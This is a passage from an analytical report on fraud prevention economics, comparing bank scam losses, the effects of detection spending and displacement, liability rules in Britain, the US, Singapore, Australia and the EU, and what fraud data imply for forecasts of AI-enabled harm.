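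Small institutions also lacked data, because a community bank may see too few frauds to train a detection model. Banks could make up for this by pooling their records, but the U.S. Treasury found that they shared much less information about fraud than about cyberattacks. Treasury predicted that fraud blocked by large firms' models would probably move to smaller institutions.

The software may since have become more affordable. In *Community Banking*, a speech to bankers and researchers, Barr (2025) said that automated fraud detection had not been cost-effective for some community banks, but hoped that the rush of companies into AI services might lower the price enough to change that. The survey of community banks he cited found that 47 per cent were focusing on AI for customer support in 2025, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, but he gave no such figure for fraud detection.

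Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) suggests that cheap detection had not transformed American banking by the end of 2025. Of the 403 institutions of various sizes it surveyed, 51 per cent said they had identified money mules' accounts only after losses occurred. Much of this detection work was still manual.

Cheaper software doesn't give a small bank more data, although a supplier that serves hundreds of small banks could train one model on all their cases. Small banks also have an advantage that doesn't depend on software. Barr pointed out that community bankers know their customers, which helps them prevent fraud. A cashier who has known a customer for years may notice something wrong with a transfer that a model classifies as ordinary.

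Large and small banks also worry about different types of fraud. According to American Banker's *Card and check schemes dominate bankers' fraud woes*, 65 per cent of bankers at national banks with more than $100 billion in assets were focused on fraud in real-time payments. At banks with between $10 billion and $100 billion, 54 per cent were most concerned about wire transfers, while community banks worried most about cards and cheques. Comparing total losses at large and small banks would therefore partly mean comparing different types of fraud.

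Cheque fraud complicates the comparison further because the bank that bears the loss may not be the one with weak defences. A criminal can steal a cheque written by a small bank's customer, alter it and deposit it in an account at a large bank. The Community Bankers Association of Illinois (2025) complained to regulators that the largest banks allowed fraudulent accounts and cheques to spread at community banks' expense. The association represents small banks, and nobody seems to publish recent cheque-fraud losses by bank size to test its claim. If the claim is right, a small bank's losses depend partly on how much large banks spend on checking new customers.

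### Scam losses at individual British banks

Britain has much better figures. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) named the 14 largest banking groups and calculated how much their customers lost to APP scams relative to the payments they made. Its *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) covers payments before 7 October 2024. The table shows eight of the groups.

| Bank | Lost to scams per £1m that customers sent | Scam payments per million sent | Scam money per £1m that customers received |
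|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Bank | £377 | 117 | £319 |
| TSB | £278 | 91 | £541 |
| Lloyds group | £218 | 92 | £133 |
| Nationwide | £207 | 103 | £113 |
| Starling | £168 | 131 | £181 |
| Barclays | £149 | 84 | £82 |
| NatWest group | £86 | 88 | £67 |
| AIB | £14 | 30 | Not among the 20 highest |

Metro Bank's customers lost 27 times as much per pound sent as AIB's. Spending doesn't seem to explain most of this variation, because banks of similar size and means have different results. Lloyds and NatWest are both among the country's largest banks, but Lloyds customers lost two and a half times as much per pound sent as NatWest customers.

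Lloyds customers made 92 scam payments per million and NatWest customers 88, so scams succeeded about equally often at the two banks. NatWest's losses by value were lower because its scam payments were smaller relative to ordinary ones. NatWest may be better at stopping large scams, or its customers may make larger ordinary payments, which would make the same losses look smaller. Starling had the highest rate of scam payments in the country but only the ninth-highest losses by value.

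The last column of the table measures how well a bank keeps criminals and money mules from using its accounts. NatWest and Barclays did well on both sending and receiving, and Metro Bank did badly on both. This would make sense if some banks invest more in every kind of defence. Nationwide does not fit the pattern, because its customers lost more than most but criminals made relatively little use of its accounts.

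Differences between banks' customers probably explain some of the variation. AIB and Danske Bank had the lowest rates of scam payments, and both do most of their British retail business in Northern Ireland. Criminals may target people there less often, or people there may be harder to deceive. Differences in reporting could also affect the figures, since TSB's promise to refund fraud victims gave its customers more reason to report scams.

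Many smaller firms had far higher rates of incoming scam money than the big banks. Prepay Technologies took in £3,132 from scams for every £1 million its customers received, and three other small firms took in more than £2,000. Nearly 11 per cent of the payments into Guavapay, another small firm, came from scams. The FCA has since stopped it from taking on new customers.

According to the PSR, smaller firms received 34 per cent of scam money and handled 19 per cent of payments by value, which makes their fraud rate by value about twice that of the 14 largest groups. The PSR also states that this rate was 41 times higher at smaller firms, which its other figures don't support. By number of payments, the rate was about eight times as high. The gap could reflect weak checks on new customers, but it could also reflect a different kind of business. Some smaller firms supply accounts that other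 companies offer under their own brands, so someone else may do part of the customer checking.

A bank's loss rate can change quickly. According to Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, Santander's customers lost £322 per £1 million in 2022, compared with £280 at both Metro Bank and Monzo. In 2024 the figures were £181 for Santander, £201 for Monzo and £377 for Metro Bank. The PSR doesn't compare individual firms across years because the 2024 data stop in October, but that probably doesn't explain a 44 per cent fall at Santander and a 35 per cent rise at Metro Bank. All three banks faced the same criminals and technology, so something particular to each bank must have changed. That could be investment, but the PSR's report doesn't give each bank's spending.

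### Why heavy spenders can look worse

Banks rarely disclose their fraud budgets alongside their losses. The firm that told American officials it had halved fraud did not say how much it spent to do so. The U.S. Treasury said its payments bureau recovered more than $375 million in a year after improving its fraud detection with AI, but that figure doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the improvement or what the improvement cost.

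Even with both figures, comparing them directly could give the wrong answer. Suppose one bank faces 1,000 attempts a year, spends heavily and stops 80 per cent, so 200 succeed. Another faces 200 attempts, spends little and stops half, so 100 succeed. The first bank has twice as many thefts as the second, but it would have had 500 with the second bank's defences. Raw data can therefore make spending look harmful, as they did in the survey of Israeli firms.

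Bank size can also make investment look more effective than it is. A large bank has both a bigger budget and more recorded frauds to train its models on. If it loses less per payment, the data may explain more of the difference than the budget does, in which case a small bank that spent the same share of its revenue would not get the same result.

McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, found that banks that invested more in AI had higher operational losses, which include fraud, legal settlements and system failures. They studied 36 large American banking groups from 2010 to 2018, using confidential reports of losses to the Federal Reserve. They measured each group's investment by the share of its employees with AI skills, which they estimated from CVs. When that share was one standard deviation higher, losses per dollar of assets were 24 per cent higher. The result came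 mainly from three types of loss, one of which was external fraud.

McLemore and Mihov tested in several ways whether banks hired AI specialists because they were losing money, and found evidence against that explanation. They looked at which universities each bank had recruited from by 2010, before most companies wanted AI staff. Banks with links to universities that were already strong in AI research could hire specialists more easily later, whatever their losses. The AI hiring predicted by these links was also associated with higher losses. Losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI staff, while high losses did not predict later hiring.

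These tests make the result harder to dismiss, but it is weak evidence about fraud defences. The AI specialists could have been working on trading or marketing. The study left out losses below $20,000, and so most thefts from individual customers. Of the remaining losses, 70 per cent by value came from problems with clients, products and business practices. The data also end four years before ChatGPT was released.

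The most useful finding for judging investment in fraud defences is that the extra losses did not persist beyond about a year. This suggests that new systems cause trouble while banks learn to use them. Groups with stronger risk management were also less affected. A bank that has just bought a new detection system might therefore look worse than other banks for a year and better after that, so a comparison of the first year alone would make the investment look like a failure.

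### What happens when only one bank improves

Following the same bank before and after it invests avoids many of these problems, but it misses any fraud that moves to other banks. Suppose a large bank faces 800 attempts a year and a small bank faces 200. Each stops 60 per cent, so 400 attempts succeed in total. The large bank then buys better defences that stop 90 per cent. The table shows the results if different numbers of attempts move to the small bank.

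| Situation | Thefts at the large bank | Thefts at the small bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both banks stop 60% | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Large bank stops 90%, no attacks move | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Large bank stops 90%, half its attacks move | 40 | 240 | 280 |
| Large bank stops 90%, all its attacks move | 0 | 400 | 400 |

When half the attacks move, thefts at the large bank fall by 280, or 88 per cent, while thefts at the small bank rise by 160, tripling. Total thefts fall by 30 per cent, but the increase at the small bank offsets 57 per cent of the large bank's reduction. One firm told American officials that it had halved its fraud, and that reduction could reflect a similar mixture of prevention and displacement.

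Displacement can't raise total thefts in this example, because an attack that moves to the small bank is no more likely to succeed than it was at the large bank before the upgrade. The total can rise if the small bank's defences are weaker than the large bank's originally were. If the small bank stops only 40 per cent of attacks, the two banks start with 440 thefts, and the upgrade increases that total once more than 60 per cent of the attacks on the large bank move.

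The example assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. Some criminals would give up, and others would avoid the small bank because, as Herley argued, they need targets that are worth the effort. AI should make moving easier, because software can now do much of the work that discourages gangs from switching banks, such as rewriting scripts and building new fake websites.

### Chip cards, extra authentication and name checks

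Researchers can learn more when a defence spreads gradually. If some shops or banks adopt it years before others, researchers can compare how fraud changes at each over the same period, which removes influences that affect them all, such as better scam software. Displacement can distort this comparison too. In the example, thefts triple at the small bank, which did not upgrade. A researcher using it as the benchmark would conclude that thefts at the large bank would also have tripled, to 960, without the upgrade, and would credit the upgrade with preventing 920 thefts, although total thefts fell by 120.

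A chip card produces a new code for each purchase, so criminals can't use stolen details to make a working copy, as they could with a magnetic stripe. Many American shops began to adopt chip readers around October 2015, when the card networks changed who had to pay for counterfeit fraud, but some upgraded later than others. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87 per cent at the shops that had upgraded.

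Total card fraud, however, rose by an estimated $0.4 billion between 2015 and 2016. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while fraud on remote payments rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so criminals who switched from counterfeit cards can't account for all of the increase in remote fraud. But the 87 per cent fall at the shops is a poor guide to how much the country saved.

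European rules on strong customer authentication require two separate proofs of identity for many electronic payments, such as a password and a phone. In 2024 the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party to the payment was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. Some of that gap must be due to the rule, but payments outside the area were probably riskier before the rule too. Criminals with stolen European cards also have a reason to use them at sellers that don't ask for the second proof, and that shift would make the rule look more effective than it is.

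Confirmation of payee, the British name check, offers a similar research opportunity. The largest banking groups adopted it first and already covered about 90 per cent of payments through the two main bank transfer systems when more firms joined in October 2023 and October 2024. Researchers could compare invoice scams at early and late adopters, but they would also have to track the receiving accounts, because a criminal could avoid the check by opening an account at a firm that had not yet joined. Frontier Economics mentions the later expansions as a possible influence on its results but does not estimate their effect.

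### British firms that started furthest behind

The best evidence on whether firms can reduce their fraud comes from mandatory data that Frontier Economics collected from 23 British payment firms. Relative to their payments, the firms with the most incoming scam money in 2023 received 25 to 40 times as much as those with the least. For outgoing scam money, the highest rates were 12 to 14 times the lowest. Firms then strengthened their controls, partly because a new rule from October 2024 made them share the cost of refunds. Most added their own monitoring or bought outside tools. The table compares each firm's fraud rate in the year after the rule with its rate in 2023.

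| | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming scam money | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or did not fall |
| Outgoing scam money | Fell by 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

The firms that started furthest behind improved the most. They also tended to describe the biggest changes, such as new detection models, while other firms described refinements to existing controls. We would expect this pattern if investment works and brings diminishing returns, because a firm with few defences can buy the measures its rivals already use, while a well-defended firm has to look for something new.

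Some of the improvement may be due to chance. Suppose a small firm's customers receive £100 million in a year, and one of them is a criminal who received £200,000 from a single investment scam. That case alone produces a rate of £2,000 per £1 million, and the rate will probably fall the next year whatever the firm does. Any group of firms chosen for having the worst rates will include some that were unlucky. Bad luck is unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five firms, but it could have made the falls look larger. The 64 per cent rise at one of the best performers is less alarming than it sounds, because it started from a low rate.

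Incoming scam money did not rise at the firms with the lowest rates, as it would have if criminals had moved their accounts there from the worst firms. The national total also fell, by £73 million a year compared with 2023, so British payment firms as a group stopped more fraud than they passed to one another. Frontier Economics thinks that APP fraud would otherwise have grown, partly because of AI, in which case the benefit was larger than the fall.

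Some fraud may have left the domestic system altogether. Individuals' losses on scam payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several years of little change. If criminals moved all of that £39 million increase from domestic payments, displacement cancelled 53 per cent of the saving. This is an upper estimate for this route, and it is close to the 57 per cent in the two-bank example. The comparison between domestic and overseas losses is inexact because only domestic losses are dated by when the victim paid.

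Payments from scam victims to cryptocurrency exchanges rose by a larger amount, from about £59 million to £153 million. These payments had been growing since the spring of 2023, before the rule was final, so the growth of cryptocurrency probably explains part of the rise. Most of them already count towards the domestic total, so adding this increase to the international one would count some losses twice.

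The firms spent an estimated extra £31 million to £42 million a year on detection and prevention. Given the £73 million fall in losses, they saved £1.70 to £2.40 for each extra pound spent. If the whole increase in international scams was displacement, the saving drops to between 80p and £1.10. These figures are rough because firms found it hard to separate the cost of the new rule from what they would have spent anyway. Some firms said their investment in stopping scams had improved their defences against every kind of fraud, while others said it had taken staff and money away from tackling other crimes.

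### The total and its distribution

An individual bank that invests in working defences will probably lose less to fraud, but it is unproven that investment accounts for most of the difference in losses between banks. The gaps between British banks are large enough for investment to explain a lot, but differences in customers, types of business and counting methods explain some of them. Nobody has published the spending figures that would show how much of the rest is due to investment.

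How much investment reduces total fraud losses depends on who else invests. When only one bank improves its defenses, it changes who loses, but the total falls only if some criminals give up or fail elsewhere. When nearly all firms improve together, as they did in Britain after 2023, criminals have fewer weak targets and the total is more likely to fall, though some criminals can switch to payments that the new controls don't cover.

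This also affects where extra spending does the most good. In the two-bank example, the large bank's upgrade prevented 120 thefts a year, after allowing for the half of its attacks that moved to the small bank. If the small bank then also goes from stopping 60 per cent of attacks to stopping 90 per cent, total thefts fall from 280 to 100. Its upgrade therefore prevents 180 thefts, more than the large bank's did, even though the small bank originally faced only a fifth of the attacks. But the small bank has less money and less data, and the large bank, which has plenty of both, gains nothing by paying for the small bank's upgrade.

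## Who bears the loss, and does that decide who invests?

Few firms pay for defences that mainly protect somebody else. Moore and Anderson (2011) put this at the centre of security economics in *Economics and Internet Security*, arguing that systems often fail because the organisations defending them don't bear the full cost of failure. If that is right, a firm's investment in stopping fraud depends on who pays when the fraud succeeds, and a new liability rule should change investment even if the technology doesn't change.

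### Phantom withdrawals

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson (1993) compared how American and British banks handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American rules required a bank to refund the customer unless it could prove the customer was cheating. Cheating customers cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. British banks told people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. In one case, a bank clerk issued an extra card for a Hastings woman's account and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank refused to believe her, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed.

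Refusing to pay also stopped British banks from learning. They argued that a computer fault would cause false withdrawals all over the country, so a disputed withdrawal near the customer's home must be the customer's fault. But thefts by bank staff also tended to happen near the customer's home, so each one seemed to confirm that the bank's systems were sound.

Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, report that British banks spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud. They suggest British staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. A bank that expects to win every dispute may buy security that looks impressive in court, but it has little reason to look for its own mistakes.

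The comparison is only suggestive, because Anderson was advising customers suing British banks when he did this research, and the two countries differed in more than their refund rules.

### Chip cards in America

The American card networks' rule change of October 2015 is a more recent test. Until then, the bank that issued a card usually paid when a criminal used a fake copy of it in a shop. Afterwards, the loss fell on the shop's side if the real card had a chip and the shop couldn't read it. By Visa's count, the number of American shops accepting chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to more than 3 million by the end of 2018. British shops had used the same technology for about a decade, so the new rule is the most likely reason for the increase. Counterfeit fraud fell sharply at the shops that upgraded, although criminals moved some of their fraud online.

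Petrol stations offer a rough comparison. The card networks postponed the liability shift for fuel pumps until April 2021, and many stations kept pumps that read only the magnetic stripe for years after shops had switched to chip readers. Liability doesn't explain the whole difference, because pumps also cost more to replace, which was one reason for the delay.

### What Americans report to the FBI

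Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* sorts the FBI's complaint figures by who usually bears the loss. Banks and other intermediaries usually pay for card fraud, identity theft, phishing and goods that never arrive. Victims usually pay for investment scams, romance scams and redirected business payments.

| Who usually pays | Reported losses, 2021 | Reported losses, 2023 | Average loss per complaint, 2023 |
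|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and other intermediaries | $915m | $628m | $1,600 |
| The victim | $6,666m | $11,489m | $38,300 |

Moore concludes that intermediaries control fraud well when they have to pay for it, and that criminals have moved to crimes that nobody with money and expertise is trying hard to stop. He argues for the "least-cost avoider" principle from American law, which puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In his view that is usually the bank. A company may lose money to the first fake invoice it receives, while its bank has seen thousands.

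The real gap is probably much smaller than the table shows, because people whose bank has refunded them have little reason to complain to the FBI. Reported losses from card and cheque fraud came to only $174 million in 2023, whereas the Federal Reserve estimated card fraud at about $7.5 billion in 2016. Using that estimate would raise the first row to about $8 billion. The two groups of crimes also differ in more than liability. Most victims in the second group made the payment themselves, and banks find such payments harder to recognise as fraud. Investment scams account for $3.1 billion of the $4.8 billion rise in the second row, and the growth of cryptocurrency could explain part of that.

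Moore's own experience is better evidence of how liability affects behaviour. He paid a fraudulent PayPal request for $789.99 after a misunderstanding with his wife, and reported it the next evening. PayPal closed the case 18 minutes after opening it, because he had authorised the payment. The money took more than another day to clear, so his bank might have stopped it. Nobody at PayPal told him to call the bank in time, although that advice would have cost the company almost nothing.

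### The British refund rule

Britain's rule of October 2024 is the best test so far because it changed different firms' liability by different amounts. Payment firms must refund most victims of APP scams, up to £85,000 a claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The rule leaves out payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most customers who took too little care.

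Before then, many large banks belonged to a voluntary refund code. According to Frontier Economics, its members refunded 68 per cent of their customers' scam losses in 2023. Firms outside the code, apart from TSB, refunded 17 per cent. Firms that received stolen money generally paid nothing. The table estimates what a £100 scam cost each kind of firm, assuming victims now get back 88 per cent, the average for cases the rule covers.

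| The firm's part in the scam | Cost to the firm before the rule | Cost to the firm now |
|---|---|---|
| Code member whose customer sent the money | £68 | £44 |
| Firm outside the code whose customer sent the money | £17 | £44 |
| Any firm whose account received the money | About £0 | £44 |

These are rough averages, but they suggest that the rule gave code members a stronger reason to look for money mules and a weaker one to stop their own customers from paying criminals. Firms outside the code gained a strong reason to do both.

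The firms' behaviour mostly fits the idea that bearing the loss leads firms to invest. Frontier Economics found that firms outside the code were more likely to describe new investment, while code members more often described refinements. One firm outside the code began a review led by its chief executive and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". A code member said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to its mule controls while another big project was under way.

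The regulator also tried to embarrass banks by publishing figures, from October 2023, that compared scam losses and refunds at the largest banking groups. Firms used these to measure themselves against rivals, but few gave them as a reason to invest, and Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly. Having to pay seems to have influenced firms more than bad publicity did.

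Frontier Economics can't rule out other causes, because the rule took effect for every firm at once and left no comparison group. Some firms outside the code started with weaker controls and might have caught up without the rule.

Critics of refund rules worry that customers who expect a refund will take less care or invent claims. So far the British figures show little of either. Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value because the customer had been careless, and 0.5 per cent because the claim was fraudulent, although some firms suspected more fraud than they could prove. Only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so both could become more common as more people learn of it.

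### Why did losses still rise?

Firms refunded £173 million in the rule's first year, 88 per cent of the losses the rule covered, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims*. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports the same percentage for the first 18 months. Yet APP losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025, and UK Finance (2026) said that refunds were "not stopping fraud".

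The rise is weaker evidence against the liability argument than it looks. If £173 million was 88 per cent of the losses the rule covered, those losses came to about £197 million in its first year, roughly a third of what UK Finance counted in 2025. Many of the other losses came from payments the rule doesn't cover because they were made before it began, sent abroad or made by larger businesses. The change in liability was also modest for the industry as a whole. Frontier Economics estimates that the share of scam losses that firms refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent, so the rule did more to shift the cost between firms than to increase it.

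The figures for the first half of 2026 are harder to explain away. Business Quarter reports that purchase scams cost victims £66 million, up from an average of £59 million per half-year in 2025. Losses to advance fee scams rose by 73 per cent from a year earlier, to £34 million. Buyers usually notice within weeks that an online purchase hasn't arrived, so most of these purchase scams probably happened when the rule had been in force for a year or more.

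The cost of prevention may be the reason. In the earlier example of a bank checking its alerts, an hour of staff time protected about £47 of customers' money. A sending bank that bears 44 per cent of the loss saves itself about £21, which is probably less than the hour costs. Liability gives a firm a reason to buy a defence only if the defence exists and costs less than the firm's share of the loss it would prevent.

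Frontier Economics weighed the fall in scams against all the firms' extra costs, including administration. It estimated a net result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain a year, after adding an estimate for scams that victims hadn't yet reported and counting all the growth in scams abroad as a cost of the rule. The rule is therefore clearly worthwhile only if scams would otherwise have grown, as Frontier Economics believes they would have.

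### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Seers, reporting for Reuters in June 2026, described Britain as the only country to mandate refunds of this kind. Other governments have chosen narrower duties or spread them across more industries.

| Place | When a firm has to pay | Industries covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | In most domestic APP scams, even if the firm did nothing wrong | Banks and other payment firms | In force since October 2024 |
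| Singapore | When the firm failed in a listed duty and the customer lost money to certain phishing scams | Banks, other payment firms and telecoms firms | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | When the firm failed in its duties to prevent and respond to scams | Planned for banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms | Law passed in February 2025; duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it |
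| European Union | Mainly when a criminal posed as the customer's bank, or the firm lacked required fraud controls | Banks and other payment firms, with some liability for platforms | Negotiators agreed terms in November 2025; not yet in application |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework assigns losses in a fixed order. The bank pays the whole loss if it failed in any of its duties, such as sending instant payment alerts or delaying risky actions for 12 hours after a customer sets up a new security token. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms firm failed in one of its own, such as blocking texts that contain known malicious links, the telecoms firm pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers scams in which criminals steal login details through fake websites and messages, so it excludes investment and romance scams, in which the victim chooses to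 pay.

Automatic refunds and lists of duties encourage different kinds of investment. A Singaporean bank that has met every duty on the list saves nothing under the framework by doing more. A British bank saves money whenever it prevents a scam the refund rule covers, by whatever method, so it has a reason to look for new defences. But it also has to pay for scams it could not realistically have stopped.

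Australia's Scams Prevention Framework also relies on duties, backed by fines that can exceed A$50 million. It is broader than Singapore's because it can reach the platforms where criminals find their victims and because it covers scams in which the victim approved the payment. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that broke the rules but have no automatic right to a refund.

Under the EU agreement, a bank would refund a customer deceived by a criminal posing as that bank. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate the bank. This gives platforms a reason to act on reports, but less reason to search for scams that nobody has reported.

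### Platforms and telecoms firms

UK Finance says that 66 per cent of British APP cases in 2025 began online and 17 per cent by phone or text. Online cases made up only 32 per cent of losses because many were small purchase scams, while phone and text cases made up 28 per cent. These shares imply that the average phone or text scam cost more than three times as much as the average online one. In the first half of 2026, online scams and phone or text scams each accounted for a third of losses.

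UK Finance represents the banks, which want technology and telecoms firms to share the cost, so it has a reason to lead with the number of cases. Its figures depend on what victims tell their banks. UK Finance doesn't check these reports, and victims don't always know where a criminal first found them. But the general pattern is probably right, since the Payment Systems Regulator published figures in 2024 showing that 69 per cent of cases and 30 per cent of losses began online.

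Platforms and telecoms firms refund almost none of this money. Anderson and Moore describe a similar problem with computer viruses. A person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but is less likely to pay to stop it from using their computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft. A platform's incentive to stop fraud can be weaker still, because criminals pay it to show their adverts.

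The most detailed evidence of what platforms earn from fraud comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025. Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It barred an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud, and it charged more to advertisers it suspected but did not bar. According to one document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Even if the team had used that whole allowance on the highest-risk adverts, it could have given up less than 4 per cent of the $3.5 billion.

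Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view, that the 10 per cent estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts, and that the 0.15 per cent figure was not a hard limit. It said that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025. A company could achieve both by working hard against scams, yet still stop short of measures that would cost it too much revenue. Meta did not publish a corrected estimate of its earnings from scams or what it spends on stopping them, so outsiders can't tell where it would stop.

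Platforms can also take precautions that banks can't. An online marketplace can verify its sellers and hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive, whereas a bank sees only a transfer to a stranger. In 2023 large technology companies signed a voluntary charter with the British government that promised more checks of this kind. UK Finance, which represents banks, says that voluntary measures have had inconsistent results and wants the government to make seller checks and secure payment compulsory. The consumer group Which? wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to enforce the fraud provisions of the Online Safety Act. Nobody has yet tested whether platforms invest more when they have to pay for scams, because the laws that would make them pay have not taken effect.

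### Is liability the real cause?

Liability better explains which firms start to invest and when. American shops bought chip readers once they became liable for counterfeit fraud, and British firms that had refunded few victims strengthened their controls once they had to reimburse them. In both cases the technology was already on sale. Investment was still necessary, since a liability rule can't stop a payment by itself, but it was mostly the means by which the rule took effect.

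Liability explains much less of the difference between firms that face the same rule. Lloyds and NatWest had both joined the voluntary code, yet Lloyds customers lost far more to scams per pound sent. Differences between the banks' customers may explain some of that gap, but the choice of defences and the skill of the staff probably matter too. Among firms under the same rule, investment has some effect of its own, although the experience of British banks in the 1990s suggests that budget is a poor measure of it.

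If firms lack money or knowledge, policymakers should pay for defences or require them, for example by funding shared data or helping small banks buy detection software. Firms that lack a reason to act should bear more of the loss and be free to choose how to prevent it. The evidence supports shifting losses to platforms, which have money and expertise but lose little when a scam succeeds. For investment scams, it supports funding or requiring defences at banks that already refund most of the losses, because those banks have a strong reason to act but no reliable way to recognise the payments.

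Small payment firms receive a disproportionate share of stolen money, so making them liable should do a lot of good. But refunds can take a large share of a small firm's income. At one firm in Frontier Economics' sample, the yearly refund bill rose by the equivalent of 2.6 per cent of revenue. A firm in that position may find it cheaper to turn away customers who look risky than to get better at telling honest customers from criminals.

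## What does the fraud evidence imply for forecasts in other domains?

Many forecasts of AI-enabled harm start from how much cheaper or more convincing attacks will become, and include little about what defenders will do. Fraud is a good test of how much that omission affects their accuracy, because some fraud forecasts are now old enough to compare with recorded losses.

### Two forecasts of AI fraud

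In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. It scored how exposed each of the 26 types of fraud the FBI tracks is to generative AI, then gave each type a growth rate under three scenarios for how widely criminals adopt AI. Deloitte advises banks to hire fraud specialists, train staff and buy better tools, but doesn't estimate how much these steps would reduce losses.

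Total losses have so far stayed close to the prediction. Steady growth towards $40 billion in 2027 would have meant losses of $16.5 billion in 2024 and $22.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. To reach $40 billion, losses would now have to grow by 38 per cent a year, compared with 26 per cent in 2025. Deloitte's conservative scenario, about $22 billion in 2027 according to Biometric Update, already looks too low.

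The match is weak evidence about AI's effect, though. The forecast starts from $12.3 billion, nearly all the losses that people reported to the FBI in 2023, so it covers internet crime whether or not criminals used AI. Those losses grew by about 57 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and by about 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Extending the earlier trend, without considering generative AI, would have given a steeper rise than Deloitte predicted. The pandemic probably inflated the earlier growth, so the slowdown doesn't show that AI helped defenders either.

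The forecast did worse on individual types of fraud. Deloitte considered business email compromise especially exposed and estimated that AI could push its losses to $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted the technology aggressively. The FBI recorded losses of $2.9 billion in 2023 and $3.0 billion in 2025. If Deloitte meant a yearly figure, losses would have to almost double in 2026 and again in 2027 to reach it. Over the same period, 2023 to 2025, investment fraud losses rose from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion, about half of the total increase.

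Criminals can use AI for both crimes, so exposure to AI doesn't explain the difference. The route the money takes may explain more. Companies usually pay by bank transfer, which a bank can sometimes freeze. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 72 per cent of investment frauds involved cryptocurrency, which a bank can't recall.

A later forecast from Deloitte does include defenders. It covers American APP fraud and uses complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It forecasts that losses will rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or to $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces society's defences. Weak defences therefore account for $3.3 billion of the $9.9 billion increase in the worse case, and the other two thirds occurs in both cases. Deloitte gives no way to tell that fraud has outpaced defences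 other than high losses.

In 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated that AI agents able to run a scam from start to finish without human help could cut the cost of running scams and fraud by 90 per cent or more, and at least double the number of successful cases. BCG gives no method, but the two figures together imply that something would still strongly limit criminals' success. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, a gang can make ten times as many attempts for the same money. If successes only double, the success rate per attempt must have fallen by four fifths.

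Better bank defences could cause that fall, but so could a shortage of money mules or of people left to deceive. The forecast depends on the cause. If defences are limiting fraud, more spending by banks might prevent the doubling, whereas a shortage of mules might prevent it even if banks spend nothing extra.

Recorded cases give mixed support to a forecast of doubling. British APP cases rose by 20 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose by 84 per cent, from 39,570 in 2023 to 72,984 in 2025, without the fully independent agents that BCG has in mind. A similar increase could therefore happen again for reasons unrelated to those agents.

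### Five questions from banking

Bank defences have worked much better against some frauds than others, and the successes share several features. The table lists these features as questions a forecaster can ask about any kind of attack.

| What helps banks | How it appears in fraud | Question for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, measurable losses | British banks record about 4 million cases a year | How often do attacks succeed, and does anyone count them? |
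| Quick feedback | A cardholder may spot a theft within days; an investment scam can take 18 months or longer to surface | How soon do defenders learn that a defence has failed? |
| Central points of control | Most scams need a bank account to receive the money | Does every attack pass a point that somebody can guard? |
| Reversible harm | Banks can freeze transfers and refund customers | Can anyone undo the damage, and how quickly? |
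| Attackers who want profit | Criminals drop targets that cost more than they yield | Would a higher cost make the attacker give up? |

Card fraud has all five features, and British losses to it have fallen relative to card spending. Investment scams paid in cryptocurrency have slow feedback, no bank that can recall the money and little chance of a refund, and they have grown fastest in the United States. This match is encouraging, but it is easy to find features that fit once the results are known. The questions are better used to find what a forecast has left out than to produce a score.

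One American case shows several of the features working together. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer received an email that appeared to come from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a criminal's account. The FBI's recovery team got the receiving bank to freeze it. In April an Oregon city government reported losing more than $6 million, and the team found the money was going to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank checked the instructions with the sender's bank, which recalled the payment. Across 3,900 such incidents in 2025, the team froze $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58 per cent. But the $1.16 billion was less than 6 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

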